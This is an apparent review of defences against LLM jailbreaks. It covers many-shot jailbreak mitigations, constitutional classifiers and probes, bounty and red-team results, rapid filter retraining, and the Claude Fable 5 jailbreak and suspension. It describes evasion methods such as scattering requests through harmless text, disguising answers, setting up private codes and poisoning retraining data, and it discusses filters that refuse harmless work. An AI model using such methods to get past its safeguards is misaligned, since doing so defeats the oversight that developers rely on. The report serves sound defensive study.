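The experiment shows what adding a warning to a prompt does, but the paper describes no classifier for deciding which prompts need one. Anthropic also didn't say how often its classifier flags harmless prompts, or whether its products add the same warning as the experiment. A business that sends long documents, or hundreds of legitimate examples, can't tell from these results whether the safeguard would interfere with its work. The researchers left measuring the safeguard's effect on usefulness to future work.

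The 2% figure was also measured on attacks that nobody had adapted to the warning. Nasr and colleagues later showed that other defences did badly once attackers tailored their prompts to those defences. Anthropic said it was watching for variations that might escape detection.

### Combining retraining with input cleaning

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with retraining. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a window of 8,192 tokens, and combined two defences:

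- Input sanitisation: the company that hosts the model removes from the user's text the special markers that separate one speaker's turn from another's. This makes the examples look less like a real conversation, though an attacker can replace the markers with made-up ones.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers retrained the model on about 4,000 examples. Some contained an attack followed by a proper reply, and half of those used made-up markers. The rest included ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, to preserve the model's normal abilities.

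They then attacked the model with the longest prompts that reliably fit, which contained 48 examples in three of the tests and 28 in the other. Two AI judges decided whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the share of replies rated inappropriate, averaged over the two judges.

| Test | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
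| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insulting the user | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitisation alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. It may work less well on a stronger model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some attacks failed on Llama only because it was too weak to interpret the unfamiliar markers.

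Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, which Anil and colleagues had been unable to do. With both defences, adding examples no longer made harmful answers more likely in three of the four tests, but it still did for the first set of harmful requests. The researchers estimated that the retrained model would begin to fail on that set at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the window they used but a small part of a million-token window.

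Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up markers in their training data. Without these markers, the model didn't learn to resist attacks beyond those it had trained on. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Their model trained on attacks with up to 65 examples and faced at most 48 in the tests. In the earlier study, the model trained on at most ten and faced up to 30, so some test attacks were longer than any it had trained on.

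Their retrained model could still learn from harmless examples. When they gave it sequences of ones and zeros paired with the words "even" and "odd", without instructions, it did essentially as well as the original model. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its score on a general conversation test hardly changed.

Retraining made the model's style somewhat worse. In long, friendly conversations, the AI judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the retrained model's only 18% to 23%. The retrained model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers think more varied training conversations would fix this.

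### Evidence from newer models

The attack still worked on some newer models in tests published in May 2026. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models before and after adding a new defence, which places one example of a refused request at the end of every prompt.

| Model | Attack success without the defence | With the defence |
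|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | Under 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | Under 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |

The rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from prompts with 256 examples, and both rose as the prompts grew longer. The paper labels the other rates as 32-example results, but this may be a mistake, because elsewhere it gives Qwen's rate as 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256. Llama's rate peaked at 64 examples, so more examples didn't always help the attacker.

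The larger models gave harmful answers less often than Claude 2.0, which did so for 31% of a similar set of requests when Anil and colleagues put 128 examples in the prompt. The studies used different judges and examples, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress.

Chen and colleagues found that the added refusal worked much better at the end of the prompt. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This may explain why refusals placed at the start did so little for Claude 2.0, while a warning at both ends worked well.

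They explain the attack as a kind of temporary retraining. In the small models they examined, a harmful request at first produced internal activity typical of harmful requests, but as the number of bad examples grew, the activity came to resemble that for harmless ones. A refusal at the end seems to shift it back. The mathematics behind this explanation is approximate, so it doesn't guarantee that one refusal will always be enough.

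The defence had only minor side effects in these tests. It added about 0.05 seconds to each request on Llama, and scores on long-document tests fell by less than one percentage point on every model tested. False refusals hardly changed on Llama but rose from 1.6% to 3.2% in one test on Qwen. Because the researchers used the same refusal for every prompt and published their code, an attacker could design a prompt to counter the defence. The researchers didn't test it against such an attack.

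*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) argues that defences that act on the input won't be enough, and calls for safety training that holds at every prompt length. It is hard to tell how close developers have come. Chen and colleagues tested none of the leading models of late 2026, whose developers may also run separate filters on requests and answers. The longest prompts in the 2026 tests contained 256 examples, which would fill less than a tenth of a million-token window if they were as long as those in Anthropic's study.

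## Filters that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's defence against long jailbreak prompts included a step that classified each prompt before it reached the model. A classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Developers can build one before launch, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for questions about biological weapons, and retrain it when somebody finds a way past it.

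### How a classifier works

An input classifier reads the user's request, an output classifier reads the model's answer, and an exchange classifier reads the two together. Each gives the text a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that it is harmful. The system blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold *t*, which leaves two kinds of error:

missed harm = P(score < *t*, given that the text is harmful)

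false refusals = P(score ≥ *t*, given that the text is harmless)

A developer who lowers a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also refuses more harmless requests. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores separate harmful from harmless text more clearly.

Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output classifier has to judge unfinished text. The first version of Anthropic's output classifier produced a new score after every token, predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful. The answer stopped as soon as a score passed a set threshold, but the user may already have read what was displayed before then.

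The developer can replace a classifier without changing the main model. Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is small enough to update far more often, and Anthropic repaired one for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Updating a filter also has fewer side effects than retraining, because it changes only what gets blocked. Ackerman and Panickssery's retrained Llama wrote slightly worse answers in friendly conversation.

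### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such filters. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a whole class of harmful answers. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need many detailed, reliable answers, and could get them all with a universal jailbreak.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry.
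2. A model without safety training writes requests of every kind on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker adds new ones.
4. The researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with harmless requests collected from contractors.

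The list of harmless content limits false refusals. In Anthropic's example, the filter should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Written rules also make the filter easier to adapt, because staff can add a new danger to the rules and generate examples of it without waiting for real attacks.

Each classifier compensates for weaknesses in the other. An attacker might tell the model to answer in a private code that the output classifier couldn't interpret, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block requests that set up such a code.

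### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described such a technique, even though an answer counted if it had only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

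The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The test also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers that allowed users to receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues then used a sample of the attackers' prompts to measure what each part contributed. With ordinary safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were barely harmful.

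For a more practical version, the researchers used a smaller model, expanded the harmless list and chose new thresholds to catch the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. This version covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this rise was not statistically significant. Broader rules led to more refusals, with the improved method refusing about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers applied it to all four kinds of weapon.

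From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close but had to give the model parts of one answer.

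According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the first question, and the four who finished needed an estimated 50 hours on average. The filter therefore made a universal jailbreak time-consuming to find but did not rule one out.

The test conditions helped the attackers in some ways. They could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapon-maker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although it could have retrained the filter in a real product. But the company planned to use smaller classifiers in its products and tune them for fewer false refusals, which might make them easier to get past.

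### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model disguise its answer in innocent-sounding language, which got past an output classifier that had no access to the request.

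These tricks can make the model perform worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggested attackers could find other tricks that hurt performance less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as it appears and takes the request into account. It is harder to get past than the old pair of classifiers but needs about 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, the researchers put a simpler check in front of it. This first check can flag exchanges freely because it only passes them on for closer examination and never refuses anything itself.

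In the final version, the low-compute check is a linear probe. As the main model writes, it computes activations, which are large sets of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for one mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

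A probe that reacted to every suspicious word would interrupt many harmless answers, so the researchers trained theirs on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Some answers also begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. The researchers' method gives most weight to the passages the probe rates most likely to be harmful, so the probe can still score the opening as harmless.

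When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it too, and the system combines their scores before they are converted to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the probe depends on the main model's activations, so developers have to train a new one for each model. Using a probe therefore gives up some of the independence that makes filters easy to update.

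The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| Design | Computing, relative to the first generation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
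| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty programme found some in the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

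Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure was an increase in refusals in a small sample, with a filter that covered only chemical weapons. In the like-for-like comparison in the table, refusals fell by just under a third, and the two intermediate designs produced fewer refusals than the final one.

### False refusals in ten million requests

Even a very low refusal rate for harmless requests affects many people when a product is popular. For example, a filter that blocks 0.05% of harmless requests would block 5,000 out of 10 million.

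| Filter | Refusal rate | Refusals in ten million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Improved first generation, all four kinds of weapon | 1.74% | 174,000 |
| Improved first generation, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points above the unfiltered model | 38,000 extra |
| First generation, in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Second generation | 0.05% | 5,000 |

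These are rough figures. Some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful, and the 38,000 rests on those 19 or so conversations.

Even an accurate filter can be wrong in most of its refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 harmful requests and ten million harmless ones, and refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, so about five out of six refusals are wrong.

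Mistaken refusals also mainly affect people whose work is close to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its filters after checking that they are legitimate and reasonably secure, which probably helps an established laboratory more than a student working alone.

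### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters already in place. Its safety policy required them, as part of a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Opus 4 before establishing that the model was capable enough to require them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, so the company could no longer rule out that the protections were needed. After releasing the previous model, Anthropic had decided to prepare them, partly to gain practice before they became essential. The precaution meant that users faced some false refusals while Anthropic was still assessing the danger.

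The filters initially covered only biological weapons. Before launch, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 test prompts, and the filters blocked 99.7% of the prompts or the answers to them. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had refused so much traffic. On two public sets of biology questions, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3%. Anthropic had not aimed to block every question in those sets, because they leave out much of the most dangerous material.

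Anthropic expected attackers to get through occasionally. It offered up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and used slower, more accurate classifiers to look for attacks the live filters had missed. It predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would exist on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. That prediction assumed quick repairs, which Anthropic thought would often take one to ten days.

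### OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards

OpenAI had the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attack its safeguards against biological misuse while the company was still building them. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week.

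OpenAI gave the testers far more help than a real attacker would have. They could use models with some safeguards removed, read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and switch off individual protections to test the others separately. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others described several product configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without passing through a filter, a problem that a better classifier would not have fixed.

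OpenAI reports that by the end of this work, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and many failed attempts that triggered warnings. An ordinary user who triggered that many warnings would probably lose their account before finding a jailbreak. OpenAI published no success rates or refusal rates from this work, so we can't compare its filters with Anthropic's.

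After ChatGPT Agent launched, the institute's American counterpart found two security flaws in it and combined them with a prompt injection to take over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed relying less on a filter that could withstand every attack and more on repairing it quickly when attacks succeed. They noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. In their method, the developer finds a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variations (a step they called "jailbreak proliferation"), and retrains the filter on them.

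To test this, the researchers chose six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts, encoded requests and conversations that escalate gradually. They gave each defence one or a few successful examples of each kind. They then measured the success rate of new attacks of the same form and, separately, of variants the defence had not encountered, such as requests in a different code. They also counted refusals of harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

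One study compared five defences on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. The best was an input classifier retrained on one example of each jailbreak and up to 1,000 generated variations. It cut the success of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average and of unseen variants by 93.6%. Filters that searched for text patterns also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on the unseen variants.

The variations accounted for much of the gain. The average success rate over both settings fell from 12% without them to about 1.3% with the full set. Writing more variations helped more than using a stronger model to write them.

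All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues describe the increase as minimal for the retrained classifier, whose threshold they had reset to keep refusals near the original level. Their measurement may slightly understate the increase, because they trained the classifier on harmless WildChat requests and then measured refusals on the same collection.

### Later tests of filter retraining

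Filters go out of date. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks shared between February and December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later, although the attackers weren't trying to evade it. When the researchers retrained a detector every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining. This works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that misses an entirely new kind of attack will label it harmless and then be retrained on that error.

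The drop can be much steeper for unfamiliar techniques. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that the existing filter LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12% of attacks from a method outside its training. The paper's own system looks for unusual requests and retrains on them. It blocked all the attacks after a median of two updates.

Anthropic tested the Rapid Response method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier bounty programme, which it divided by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks, and the success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

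The security company Sangfor has used a similar process in a product since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

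Retraining can sharply increase false refusals. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on deceptive pop-ups aimed at agents that browse the web. It then stopped every attack but also flagged many legitimate pop-ups. *CAITLYN* (2026), which tested a system that writes new detection rules for injected instructions, found a much smaller increase in false alarms.

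| Update | Attacks missed, before and after | Harmless cases blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons filter | 11% → 0.53% | 17.9% → 21.5%, on advanced biology questions |
| Web agents, first agent | 91.5% → 0% | 1.1% → 38.9% |
| Web agents, second agent | 87.0% → 0% | 1.1% → 76.7% |
| Injected instructions | 38 of 38 → 0 of 38 | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| Sangfor, gambling | 57.4% → 1.1% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
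| Sangfor, role-play | 2.6% → 2.3% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but Sangfor's results show that an update can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. Its original filter blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play requests, presumably because role-play is common in jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues made about half of the new training examples harmless. For gambling, the harmless examples were requests with a legitimate purpose, such as discouraging it, so the filter couldn't succeed by blocking every request about gambling.

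### Why attacks have to come to light in time

The Rapid Response benchmark starts once the developer has an example of the new attack, but in practice somebody has to find one first. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise harmful answers by reviewing them after users had received them, so some attackers would succeed before the repair began.

Filters are especially likely to miss new kinds of harm when the requests look ordinary. In Sangfor's tests, AdaptiveGuard never detected two new kinds of misinformation because the wording was not unusual. Sangfor's own process compares the meaning of each conversation with its training data, but alerts staff only after at least 30 similar conversations. Customers' complaints still reveal many of the gaps in the filters.

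Developers also have to be careful about which examples they use for retraining, because *Rapid Poison* (2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the process by submitting specially altered jailbreaks. Partly for this reason, Sangfor has staff confirm each new threat, even though this is somewhat slower.

Whether a repair arrives in time depends on how long the harm takes. Anthropic expects an amateur weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a repair within ten days could cut off most of that help. Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret might have longer to use it, which is why Anthropic pays for reports of jailbreaks and monitors black markets. If a few answers are enough to cause harm, retraining comes too late, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker in such cases.

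## Claude Fable 5: safeguards built before launch and repaired after it

Few customers ask about the subjects that Anthropic's weapons filters cover, but hacking is harder to filter because programmers and security staff need much of the same help as attackers. Anthropic built hacking filters before releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government learned that researchers had got past them, and it ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to take the model offline for 19 days.

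### Where the hacking ability came from

Fable 5 followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws that an attacker can use (vulnerabilities) and at writing code that uses them (exploits). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

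Earlier models could do very little of this. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The ability was narrower than that number suggests, because almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws when Anthropic turned the experiment into a regular test, according to the model's system card. Mythos Preview still beat the older models after the testers removed those two flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests.

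Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives largely the same explanation. This is plausible because finding a flaw takes much the same understanding of code as fixing one. But Anthropic describes its training data only in broad terms, so outsiders can't check the explanation, and some of the coding tasks may have unintentionally taught hacking skills.

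If the explanation is right, training the hacking skill away would probably have made the model a worse programmer, because the same improvements made it better at both hacking and patching software. Anthropic instead restricted who could use the model.

### Project Glasswing

This capability surfaced before any customer had the model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company decided not to offer the model to the public because of test results. According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require that decision.

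Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It monitored the partners for misuse but didn't block any requests, because security staff often have to attack their own systems to test them.

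By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws had become the slow part. As of April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic itself had found. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The restricted release gave defenders a head start of uncertain length, but nobody else could use the model, even for work unrelated to security.

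### What Fable 5 launched with

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later. The safeguards must have been further along than the announcement suggested, because by 5 June outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts to break a very similar set. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was largely due to the company's greater confidence in its guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

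Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners on the same day. Fable 5 came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development. Another classifier was meant to detect distillation, which The Hacker News (2026) explains as extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing model.

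The cyber classifiers used the same two-stage design as Anthropic's newer weapons filters. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated red teams. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considered the main route to widespread abuse. After the model returned in July, Anthropic described the four categories the classifiers sort requests into.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
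|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
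| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a security qualification | Allow |

The same activity can fall into different risk categories. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other models could find it, and high-risk if only Fable 5 or a top expert could. A classifier can't easily tell from a request how hard the flaw will be to find, so it will probably misclassify some requests near this boundary.

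Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by adding a "safety margin", a band of requests that it blocked even though they were probably harmless. The margin also gave some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that got only slightly past the filter would mostly get answers to harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

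A fallback made it less disruptive when the filter blocked a harmless request. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered any blocked request, and the app notified the user of the switch. A programmer whose harmless question triggered the filter still got an answer, though from a weaker model. Businesses that used the API got a refusal with a reason unless they set up a fallback themselves.

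Opus 4.8 handled the flagged requests, so Anthropic considered Fable 5 no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8. The filter blocked access to much greater ability. In a test of writing Firefox exploits, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this hurt its dealings with customers. According to the system card, Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and left their precision for later.

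### How the filters did in testing

Before launch, Anthropic had several groups attack the cyber safeguards. Some tested them on Fable 5 itself and others on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. Anthropic reports their results in the system card.

| Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some attacks of several steps |
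| Public bounty programme | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bounty programme | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

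The automated attacker provides the clearest evidence that the new filters helped. It completed 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% of the same tasks with Opus 4.8, each protected by its usual safeguards. It could also go back and try another route after a block, as a real attacker could. Participants in the bounty programmes couldn't do this, and they had no API access for automating their attacks, so their low success rates are less reassuring.

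No tester found a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute had made quick progress and was still working when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic launched the model knowing that narrower jailbreaks existed. The company expected the filters to hold for several days against continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak.

### The suspension

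Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report and responded with export controls, which are legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
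| By 12 June | The US government learns of Amazon's report |
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide with a new classifier |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department issued it. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models stayed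 available, so customers could move their work to Opus 4.8.

The shutdown was the first safeguard to reach users after Amazon's report. Anthropic hasn't given the report's date, so the time between the two is unknown, but it was three days at most if the researchers did their work after the public launch. Users waited another 19 days for a safeguard that let them use the model. A year earlier, Anthropic had predicted that repairs to its weapons filters would often take one to ten days. Training the new classifier probably wasn't the main reason for the longer wait, since Anthropic also had to review the evidence with the government and Amazon and wait for the order to be lifted.

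### The new classifier

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic expects any information the model provides to be too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for variations on that technique or for attackers who adapt to the classifier.

Anthropic says the repaired filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figures. Debugging is on Anthropic's list of uses that the filter isn't meant to block. The repair made an existing problem worse, since Anthropic had already set an unusually wide margin at launch and many users had complained about it. Fallback to Opus 4.8 reduced the effect for people using the apps.

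The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. Tom's Hardware confirms that CAISI reviewed them before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the original safeguards, whose failure had prompted the order. But the verdict favours Anthropic, and Anthropic doesn't describe the tests behind it.

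### Was the suspension justified?

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argues that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argues that applying such a standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. The testing record supports this, since outsiders have found a way past nearly every filter they have attacked for long enough.

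Anthropic also compared Fable 5 with weaker models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If attackers could get this help from other models, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop them.

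The comparison shows that what the Amazon researchers obtained was not very dangerous, but it can't show everything that others might have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic worked with Amazon and the government on the review and concluded that the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos-class models, but the published evidence comes from Anthropic. The company also described the behaviour as routine defensive work. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code, since Anthropic's own scheme classes exploit development as high-risk.

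The government's reasons are harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without giving details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made significant progress and that it had committed to work with the government on standards for security assessments. This suggests that the government also wanted a more dependable way to check such models.

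A stronger case for acting quickly is that only the safeguards kept the public from using the model's ability to write exploits, which far exceeded that of Opus 4.8. Researchers had bypassed the safeguards within days of launch, and the UK institute had already managed some multi-step attacks. The government couldn't know at first whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, which could justify a short suspension while experts investigated.

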